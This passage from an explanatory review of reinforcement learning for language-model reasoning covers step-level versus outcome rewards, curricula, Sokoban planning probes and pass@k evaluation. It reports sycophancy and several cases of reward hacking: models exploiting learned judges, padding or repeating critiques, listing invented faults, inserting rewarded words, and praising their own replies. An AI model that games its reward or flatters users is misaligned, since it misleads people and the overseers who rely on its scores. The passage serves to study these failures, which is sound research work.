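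Human preferences are probably not the only source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on scores from automated judges, whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and among values chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

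### Judging the steps

Asking people to judge each step should make mistakes in a fluent argument easier to catch. Uesato and colleagues compared supervising each step (process supervision) with supervising only the final answer, using a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K word problems. One version learned only from final answers, by the STaR method. Another imitated complete human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because people supplied every step.

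The two versions' final answers were about equally good. When the most common answer from 96 attempts was used for each problem, the first version got 23.5% of problems wrong and the second 22.3%. But among solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% of the first version's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These estimates are noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough. In one faulty solution, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly got 6 masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied to reach the right answer of 12.

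Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models, one on final answers and one on human labels for the steps. The step-by-step predictions of the model trained on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the final answer.

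This made the reward model a better source of reward than the answer check it had learned from. For models never trained on human-written solutions, using it instead of the answer check cut the share of right answers with faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. The most direct test of step labels used a model trained to imitate human solutions. After reinforcement with the step-trained reward model, 12.9% of its answers were wrong, and 3.8% of its right answers had faulty steps. With the reward model trained on final answers, the figures were 12.7% and 3.4%. So on grade-school maths, human step labels gave no measurable advantage as a reward. The researchers warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in maths a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

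Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Their PRM800K dataset contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. To get more out of each label, the researchers concentrated on wrong-answer solutions that their current reward model rated highly. The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution.

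The researchers then sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and let the reward model pick one. A reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent science and maths exams, it scored 72.9% when choosing from 100 solutions, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used the large step-trained model in place of human labellers to provide both kinds of supervision on the same solutions. Step supervision did better at every amount of data tested.

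Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning in these experiments. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and tested only how well each reward model could choose among the finished solutions. The results are strong evidence that training a reward model on step labels makes it a better judge of hard maths, but they don't show whether a model trained on that judge's scores would reason better.

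### Why step scores are risky as a training reward

Choosing among finished answers is a much easier test of a judge than training a model against it. Choosing the best of 100 solutions can make any particular solution at most 100 times as likely as before, and the candidates all come from the original model, so they resemble the solutions the judge learned from. Training has no such limit, so over thousands of updates the policy can move towards any text that scores highly, including text unlike anything the labellers saw.

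Scoring each step creates further loopholes. If the reward adds up the step scores, a policy can increase its reward by padding its solution with trivial but true statements. If the reward multiplies probabilities, extra steps can only lower it, which favors fitting the work into fewer steps. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that step-level reward models learn from imperfect labels, and that policies trained directly on their scores can exploit the resulting errors without reasoning any better.

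*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a network trained to judge answers. The network earned process reward when its written critiques resembled critiques by people. Late in training, it began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

DeepSeek decided against learned judges for the reasoning tasks in R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that neural reward models, whether for outcomes or for steps, were open to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning and took a lot of computing to retrain. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's history, gives two more of DeepSeek's objections to step rewards. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

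*DeepSeek-R1* describes a model exploiting a reward model for helpfulness. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final reinforcement stage. This is good evidence that optimising for what a judge likes can damage reasoning, but only indirect evidence about rewards for individual reasoning steps.

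### How step checking came back

Much of the later work tries to get step labels without paying people. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, which scores each step by how often rollouts restarted from it reach the right answer. This measures how promising a step is, which can differ from whether it is true. After writing "23 − 20 = 4", for example, a model can still correct the error and reach the right answer, 9. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models still have difficulty finding the first wrong step. It uses a symbolic checker to construct solutions with an error in a known place.

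*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) takes its labels from inside a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. The method scores each step of a solution by the model's confidence in this routing. A reward model trained on these scores then picks the weakest step in a solution, and the solving model rewrites everything from that point. As in Lightman and colleagues' work, the reward model helps solve problems but doesn't supply a reward for training.

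In late 2025, DeepSeek returned to learned judges for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to score whole proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. They then trained a verifier, a language model that writes an analysis of a proof's faults and ends with a score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

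Given a flawed proof, the verifier could earn the full reward by predicting the right score while listing faults that didn't exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model on experts' ratings of the analyses to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward. The second model's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

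The model that wrote proofs also had to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, based on the score it predicted and the faults it listed. A worthless proof that the model rated perfect earned 0. A worthless proof earned up to 0.24 if the model rated it accurately and explained what was wrong, and a rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. The best way for the model to raise its reward was therefore to find and fix faults before finishing.

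This design answers some of the objections to step rewards. Nobody has to define a step, because the verifier describes faults in words wherever it finds them. Shao and colleagues also accepted the extra work of retraining the verifier as the proof writer improved, and in the last two rounds the new labels came entirely from repeated automatic checks.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the model can't merely have learned to fool its verifier. The results took a great deal of search, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, and it isn't clear how much the training alone contributed. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when each wrote proofs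 in a single pass, but the verifier from its own training graded those proofs.

Training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably teach it to check solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained one copy of a model to solve maths problems and another only to judge whether its own answers were right, with a program supplying the correct verdicts. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solving left its accuracy at judging another model's solutions almost unchanged, at 46%, while training it on judging raised that accuracy to 62%. A 3-billion-parameter model got worse at judging when trained on solving. Training on solving improved a 7-billion-parameter model's judging by about 4 points, nearly as much as training on judging did, so the two skills may be less separate in larger models.

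Training to judge, in contrast, consistently helped with solving. Copies trained only to judge solved about as many problems as copies trained to solve them. At 7 billion parameters, they averaged 38.4% and 38.9% respectively across six tests, and the copy trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. Perhaps a model that can tell when it has gone wrong needs less of the aimless rechecking that lengthens responses. These verdicts, like most RLVR rewards, require problems with known answers.

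### Thinking before a reply that no program can check

For an essay outline or a meal plan, there is no answer to check and often no agreed set of steps. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to write a chain of thought and then a reply, with an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences scoring only the reply. The chain of thought affects the reward only through its effect on the reply, as the steps before an answer do in RLVR.

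The researchers trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7 billion, using GRPO on about 7,500 requests from real users. Most runs began with fine-tuning on 6,000 examples in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had written out a thinking process. For every thinking model, they trained a matching one that replied directly, so that thinking was the only difference.

Thinking helped with conversation. On three chat benchmarks, the best Llama model averaged 44.0 with thinking and 35.8 without it, and the other fine-tuned models gained between 3 and 8 points. These results call for some caution because language models graded the benchmarks, and training a model on one automated judge may raise its scores from another even if people would not prefer its answers. However, in a blind human comparison on 50 prompts, the thinking version of one Llama model also did better, winning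 62% of the time against the version that answered directly.

Reinforcement also changed the thinking itself. Before it, the best Llama model tended to outline sections and subsections and follow them in order. Afterwards, it more often started by listing the requirements of the request, grouped related ideas, and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. In a run without prior fine-tuning, both the thinking and the replies grew longer during training.

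These habits didn't carry over to problems with checkable answers. On 500 MATH problems, the best Llama model scored 45.2% with thinking and 50.6% without. Fine-tuning had lowered the Llama model's score to 40.6%, and the thinking version only recovered to the original level. Thinking changed the scores of the other models trained with GRPO by less than a point. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, the Llama model scored 13.3% before any of this training, and the best trained version scored 10.8%. The two conditions in the maths comparison differ less than they appear to, because a model that "replies directly" can still write the steps of a solution in its reply.

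Transfer from maths to chat was also poor. Without prior fine-tuning, a Qwen model trained by reinforcement on maths alone averaged 25.5 on four chat and writing tests, while one trained on preferences averaged about 35. A policy seems to learn the kind of thinking that its training rewards, and planning a helpful reply has less in common with solving an equation than calling both "thinking" suggests. Training on an equal mix of chat and maths prompts improved both, and in that setting the thinking model did better throughout.

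Thinking also made it easier to exploit the reward. Bhaskar and colleagues gave a bonus reward to replies containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of the thinking model's replies and 19% of the direct model's, but the direct model caught up by step 100. Under the normal reward, the thinking model used fewer bullet points than the direct model, but it praised its own replies more and ended more of them with an offer meant to keep the user talking.

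The improvement in chat could come partly from imitating Gemini's thinking. Bhaskar and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from new habits and how much comes from strengthening old ones. But imitation can't be the whole explanation. When they applied the preference reward directly to the Llama and Qwen base models, with only an instruction to think first, thinking still raised the chat average by 5.8 points for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen.

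## Can reward alone produce multi-step reasoning?

Reward training strengthens what a model already does sometimes, and an untrained model seldom gets several steps right in a row. Suppose each step has a 30% chance of being right. The model then earns a reward in 9% of attempts at a two-step problem, but in only about six per million attempts at a ten-step problem (0.3¹⁰). More often than not, 100,000 attempts at the ten-step problem would all fail.

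Training on easier problems that use the same kind of step helps a great deal. The model earns a reward in 30% of its attempts at a one-step problem, which is often enough to learn from. If this training raises its reliability to 90% per step, the model will solve 35% of ten-step problems, even if none appeared in training. This assumes that the model already strings steps together, which is part of what the reward would have to teach.

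### A task that needs steps

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reward for the final answer can teach a small network to work step by step, provided some training problems are easy. In the paper's task, chain identification, the input describes two separate chains of numbered points, and the model must find the end of the chain containing a given starting point.

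In one example, the chains are 3→7→1→5 and 2→8→4→6. The input lists the six arrows in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, such as 7. The model then writes numbers one at a time until it reaches an end, 5 or 6. With 7 as the starting point, the reward is 1 for ending on 5 and 0 for ending on 6. The output "1, 5" follows the chain directly, "3, 7, 1, 5" takes a detour, and "4, 5" jumps to the wrong chain and back by luck, but all three receive the same reward.

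A model could also try to write 5 immediately. To show that this fails in general, Ran-Milo and colleagues use circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence in a single pass. If the network stores its numbers with limited precision, the whole pass can be reproduced by a circuit of fixed depth that gets wider as the input grows. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

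Chain identification is at least as hard as applying a long list of rearrangements to five objects and checking whether they all end up back in place. That problem seems to need more depth, because every problem in the class NC¹ translates into it, and NC¹ circuits can get slowly deeper as the input grows. The proof turns the rearrangement problem into the question of whether a path from one point passes through a second point. It then makes two copies of the path and crosses them over just after the second point. A route that starts on the first copy ends on the second only if it passes through the crossing, so finding where it ends shows whether the original path passes through the second point.

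Therefore, if a fixed-depth transformer could solve chain identification in one step at every length, all of NC¹ would be inside TC⁰. Complexity theorists widely believe that this is impossible, but no one has proved it, so the theorem has to assume it.

The theorem shows only that a one-step model gets at least one input wrong at some chain lengths. For chains of n points, the guaranteed loss of reward is 1/((2n)! · 2(n − 1)), which for n = 5 would be about one part in 29 million. A deep network might still answer nearly all short chains correctly in one step. But the argument also applies to any fixed number of written steps, so a model that solves chains of every length has to write more steps as the chains get longer.

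### Why training fails without easy examples

With written steps, even a one-layer transformer can solve the task by repeatedly looking up the arrow that leaves the current point and writing the point at the other end. But Ran-Milo and colleagues also construct a network whose steps go back and forth along the correct chain for arbitrarily long and that still earns almost the full reward. So it isn't obvious which method training will find.

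Their main theorem covers networks that start out somewhat more likely to step forward than backward. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, following the policy gradient makes forward steps as close to certain as desired. The training time grows with the square of the chain length. The trained network can then follow a chain from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any in its training problems.

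A companion theorem covers training without the easy problems. If no training problem starts within, say, the last tenth of the chain, the network learns almost nothing. The training time needed to noticeably change its behaviour grows exponentially with the chain length.

The proofs of both theorems depend on what happens when the network makes a long jump, meaning a move that changes its distance from the end of a chain by two or more. After such a jump, by symmetry, it is equally likely to finish at either end. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

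S = (1 − h) S₀ + h/2

where h is the probability of at least one long jump and S₀ is the chance of success without one. Suppose the network makes a long jump 20% of the time at each step. Starting two steps from the end, it can reach the end without a jump 64% of the time. From ten steps away the figure is 11%, and from fifty it is about 14 in a million. Nearly every reward on a fifty-step problem is then a coin flip, unrelated to whether the steps were good. The network is still rewarded about half the time, so the difficulty is a lack of information in the rewards, rather than a lack of rewards. This probably also explains why training settles on the direct route, since every detour adds chances to jump.

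The theorems apply to a very simple network with one layer and a linear form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. Training changes only the attention weights, using exact averages instead of sampled attempts. The other weights already encode which points each arrow connects. The network can write only points, never the same one twice in a row. The positive theorem also requires a gap between the easy and hard training problems, a requirement the researchers think is an artefact of their proof.

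In experiments without these simplifications, reward alone was enough for networks to learn this task. The experiments trained one-layer networks on sampled attempts, starting from random weights very close to zero, so the networks had practically no initial preference for stepping forward. With chains of 12 points, the trained network reached 99.3% accuracy and followed the chain directly on 94.2% of test problems. When the training problems all started within four steps of the end, the network solved every test problem, including those that started eleven steps away.

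### The same effect in language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two language models with about 3 billion parameters each. Each problem was a shuffled system of equations in 15 variables whose values were 0 or 1. One equation might set x₉ to the remainder of x₆ + x₁₅ after division by 2. The model had to find the value of one variable, and the reward depended only on the answer and its format. In the hardest problems, the longest path from a given value to the target had 14 steps. The table shows accuracy on those problems after training on each of three training sets.

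| Training problems | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 14 steps only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 steps | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 steps | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The models trained only on the hardest problems were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing, since every answer is 0 or 1. At a 50% success rate, 99% of GRPO groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, so the advantages were seldom zero, but they mostly depended on which guesses happened to be right. The models could have learned more from problems that were all easier than the test.

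The mixed sets were also more varied, which might have helped by itself. To check, the researchers compared two sets with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Qwen reached 96.8% when the levels ranged from easy to hard and 52.9% when they were all hard. Training on very easy problems alone didn't work either, though it had worked in the experiments with one-layer networks.

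Another experiment used a model with 100 million parameters, pretrained on worked arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. After reward training on 20-operation problems alone, it solved 43% of such problems at least once in 128 attempts. Training on a mix of problems with 10 to 20 operations raised this to 85%. The easier problems in the mix were close to what pretraining had covered, near the limit of what the model could already do. These results show that easy problems matter for language models too, but all three models had been pretrained, so reward may not have created their ability to take a single step.

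### How large can the gaps be?

A mixture of easy and hard problems may still leave gaps in difficulty that training cannot easily cross. If a model is equally reliable at every step and solves half of all eight-step problems, it will solve a quarter of sixteen-step problems but only about one in a thousand eighty-step problems. It can learn from the sixteen-step problems straight away, but it will learn almost nothing from the eighty-step ones because it so rarely earns a reward on them.

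In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyze a one-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention that must apply a list of operations in order. A fixed part of the network already performs any single operation almost perfectly, so training only has to teach the attention layer which operation comes next. They prove that when training uses an outcome reward and only long problems, the initial slope of the expected reward is exponentially small in the number of steps. Imitating full solutions avoids this problem because the network gets feedback on every step.

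Training on problems of mixed lengths can overcome the barrier with outcome rewards alone. If each length is a small multiple of the one before, progress on the shorter problems makes the next length learnable before training stalls, and no one has to schedule the problems. If the multiples are large, accuracy on the longer problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises abruptly. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. A jump in a training curve that looks like sudden insight may therefore reflect gaps between the problem lengths used in training.

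### What the starting policy has to contain

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) address what a network needs at the start, beyond these particular tasks. They define a thought action as one that earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world, such as writing an intermediate step. They prove that an idealised form of reinforcement learning selects a thought action only if the existing policy already does better after it. In the apple problem, reward favours writing "23 − 20 = 3" only if the model is then more likely to reach 9.

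Language models seem to meet this condition. Hanna and Corrado asked eleven models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums in the prompt. The partial sums raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 5% to 96%, and that of a Llama 2 model of the same size from 0% to 49%. The researchers supplied the correct partial sums, so the models only had to do the last addition. The models could use good steps, but the test doesn't show how often they would write such steps themselves.

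A second experiment used a small grid where an agent had to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left. The agent could also output the letters A and B, which had no effect on the grid. Some agents first learned to imitate a scripted player that output A before heading for the lower right and B before heading for the upper left. Reward for completing the full route then taught these agents to output A, go to the first corner, output B, and go to the second. Pretrained agents that couldn't output letters learned more slowly. Agents that started from random weights never learned the task, with or without letters. Reward therefore combined two skills that the pretrained agents had already learned by imitation. However, the agents that started from random weights had no easier version of the task to practise on, so their failure doesn't show that pretraining is always necessary.

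### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless early move can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained networks to play Sokoban using rewards and no human examples. The networks had no built-in search procedure or simulator of the game.

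The best-known version has three layers that keep a grid-shaped memory matching the board, and it updates this memory three times before each move. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. To test whether trained networks could use extra time, Guez and colleagues made them stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level. The pause improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, although the networks received no new information. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory didn't improve.

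Planning would be expected to produce a gain from extra time, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans inside a network of the same design. Each of its layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take weighted sums of these numbers, to predict what the agent would later do at that square. One probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would next step onto it, and from which direction. They took the correct labels from the agent's later moves in recorded games.

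A probe with only 160 weights can compute little by itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's memory did far worse, so the memory must contain information about future moves that is hard to read off the board. The predictions, when drawn as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first few moves, the routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes a longer route replaces a blocked one. When the agent had to stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network were using the time to improve a plan.

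A network can store information without using it, so Bush and colleagues also edited the memory. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. A probe assigns each possible prediction a list of 32 weights, and adding that list to a square's memory pushes the network towards representing that prediction. The researchers added the list for "never" to squares along the short route and the list for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. With random edits of similar size, it did so in about 30%. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the edits worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

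These edits are good evidence that the stored plan affects what the agent does, since they marked only the start of the long route and the network had to work out the rest. They are weaker evidence that the network compares plans and rejects bad ones, for which Bush and colleagues mainly offer individual examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly fill this gap by tracing the computation in another Sokoban network. They found that negative values at obstacles spread backward along a planned route, erasing its last few steps and letting an alternative emerge, which is a form of backtracking that nobody programmed.

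Planning also appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues compared versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps and found that only those with clearly readable plans reliably benefited from extra time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in a retrained network the benefit appeared within 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. It may have shrunk because the network had learned to solve most medium levels without extra time.

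### Why language is harder

The Sokoban networks did have help, including rewards for partial success. Besides 10 points for finishing a level, they earned 1 point for each box they pushed onto a target and lost 1 for pushing it off again. They also trained on 900,000 levels of varying difficulty. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of those levels, and Guez and colleagues suggest that a larger set provides a natural curriculum, with easier levels leading to harder ones. The network's design also mattered, since a recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory solved only 74% of new levels after the same amount of play.

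The agent also chooses among only four moves, which allows about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of 20 tokens, almost all of them gibberish. A network starting from random parameters would find even a one-step word problem hard to learn, because it would first have to produce readable text by chance. Any rewards would mostly go to correct numbers guessed by chance, with no reasoning to reinforce.

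*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) formalizes this limit for a simplified class of language models. If an algorithm can only sample from the base model, its minimum running time depends on coverage, which is roughly how much probability the base model already assigns to good responses. Clever exploration can reduce the number of rewards the algorithm needs, but not this minimum running time. Pretraining gave even DeepSeek-R1-Zero a reasonable chance of early success, as the easy levels and partial rewards did for the Sokoban agent.

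## How is reasoning ability measured?

Researchers assess what reward training adds to a network by counting the problems it solves, which depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@1 is the network's average accuracy with one attempt per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the expected pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test.

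### Estimating pass@k

Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from samples. They could make k attempts and see whether any is right, but the result would vary a lot from one try to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that is now standard. It uses a larger number of attempts, n, of which c are correct:

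1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the share of sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, 2 of them are correct, and k is 8. Of the 12,870 ways to choose 8 attempts, 3,003 include neither correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. Using the observed success rate of 2/16 as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give only 0.66. That shortcut is too low on average, because underestimating p lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

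When k equals n, the estimator gives 1 if any attempt at a problem is correct and 0 otherwise. A pass@k curve is therefore noisiest at its far end. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended pass@k from programming to all tasks with checkable answers, and typically set n to the largest k on each curve, such as 128 or 1,024.

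### Why two models can swap places

Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while model B always solves six of them and never solves the other four. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. With one attempt per problem, A scores 0.10 on average and B scores 0.60. More attempts don't change B's score, but A's average rises to 0.57 with eight attempts, passes B's score with nine, and exceeds 0.99 with 64.

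Someone who wants one answer is better off with the model that is more accurate on a single attempt. Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the correct one, and pass@k in effect assumes a perfect judge. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters for an early OpenAI model that wrote short programs. It solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when the benchmark's own tests picked the best of 100 attempts. When the pick was instead the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

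A researcher deciding which model to train further with GRPO might prefer model A, because GRPO needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Groups of eight rollouts from model A contain both 57% of the time, while those from model B never do.

Yue and colleagues found that real pass@k curves cross too, with base models overtaking their reward-trained versions at large k. Many researchers treat pass@k at large k as a measure of what a model can do. For example, *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses pass@256 to measure "reasoning capacity".

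Temperature and the choice of problems can distort such comparisons. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. For one model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where variety helps. Choosing only problems that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts guarantees it a pass@256 of 100% on them, which no other model can beat. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) avoids this by using one set of base-model attempts to sort the problems by difficulty and another to score them.

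### What a large number of attempts hides

Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴), so it would score about 64% on pass@1,024.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Before reward training, the model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but random guessing would almost certainly have done so too.

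They propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. With τ at 20%, model A scores 0 and model B still scores 0.60. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 1,024, half of this weight falls on success rates below 0.07%, which is lower than random guessing would achieve on the AIME.

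A threshold of 20% removes most lucky guesses, but it also discards rare successes that came from sound reasoning, which matter most for determining whether a base model already has an ability. Someone has to read the reasoning steps to distinguish these successes from guesses.

Yue and colleagues did this for the 2024 AIME. They first had a base model answer the 30 problems without writing any steps, and removed those it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time, since these seemed guessable. This left 18. They then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems, where average accuracy was below 5%. The base model solved seven of these. The researchers could clearly judge six of the seven, and five of those had at least one sound solution. The reward-trained model solved six, four of them with sound steps. Most of these rare successes were probably not luck, though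 the sample is very small.

### Counting the steps as well as the answer

Process-verified accuracy counts an attempt as correct only if both the steps and the answer are right. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) automates this check for arithmetic word problems generated by a program. Each problem starts as a graph showing which quantities depend on which others. For the apple problem, the graph would link 23 and 20 to the number left after lunch, and that number and 6 to the total.

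A second program extracts each quantity defined in the model's solution, along with its value and the quantities used to calculate it. The attempt passes only if every quantity in the original graph appears with the right inputs and value, and the final answer is correct. Extra steps are allowed. The solution "23 − 20 = 4. 4 + 6 = 9." fails at the first step. Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to every attempt when they calculate pass@k, which removes nearly all lucky guesses.

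The rule can also reject good reasoning. A model that added the 6 new apples first and then subtracted 20 from 29 would fail, because the number left after lunch never appears. This probably matters little for Zhang and colleagues' models, which learned from solutions in one fixed format, but it would matter for a chatbot that can solve a problem in many different ways.

Most problems don't come with a graph, so people or other models have to judge the steps. CoT-Pass@K, for instance, requires a correct chain of thought as well as a correct answer. But judges need a rule for mistakes that the model later fixes. Suppose a model writes "23 − 20 = 4", then corrects it to 3 and answers 9. *Hard2Verify* (2025) instructs graders to mark the first step wrong, along with any later step that builds on it. *OPV* (2025) instructs them to count a step as correct if the model later revises it properly.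 The choice of rule could affect a comparison between a base model and a reward-trained one, since reward training often makes self-correction more common.

People also disagree about individual steps, as the annotators in the study by Uesato and colleagues often did. And even a perfect judge of written steps couldn't tell whether the model had used them to reach its answer.

### Small tests and changeable settings

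Chance alone can change a model's score substantially on a test as small as the 30-problem AIME. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. Scores on the AIME and on a 40-problem test varied by as much as 13 to 15 points. The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in the model's attempts, but not in the choice of the 30 problems.

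Other choices mattered about as much. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Limits on response length lowered scores by cutting off solutions before the answer, which disadvantages models that write long solutions.

The format of the prompt can bias a comparison between a base model and its trained version. Instruction-tuned models did worse without the chat format they had learned, while some base models did better without it. If reward training mainly teaches a model to handle the test's format, its score rises even though its reasoning hasn't improved.

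Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions. The table shows average accuracy in percent for some of them. R1-Distill is a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions written by a larger one, and MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, starting point | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
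| Open-RS1, after reward training | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR, after reward training | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, starting point | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR, after reward training | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero, after reward training | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

The Open-RS models were reported to gain 10% to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the models that started from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests. LIMR and Oat-Zero clearly improved on MATH500 and AIME 2024, but not on AIME 2025.

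Hochlehnert and colleagues take the gap between the two AIME years as a sign of overfitting, in which the training recipes suit the older test too closely. That is plausible, but each test has only 30 problems, and a model that solves fewer than three of them gives little to measure. The retest is a good reason to distrust gains of a few points, but not a change as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's on AIME 2024, about 19 problems out of 30.

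### Training the same model twice

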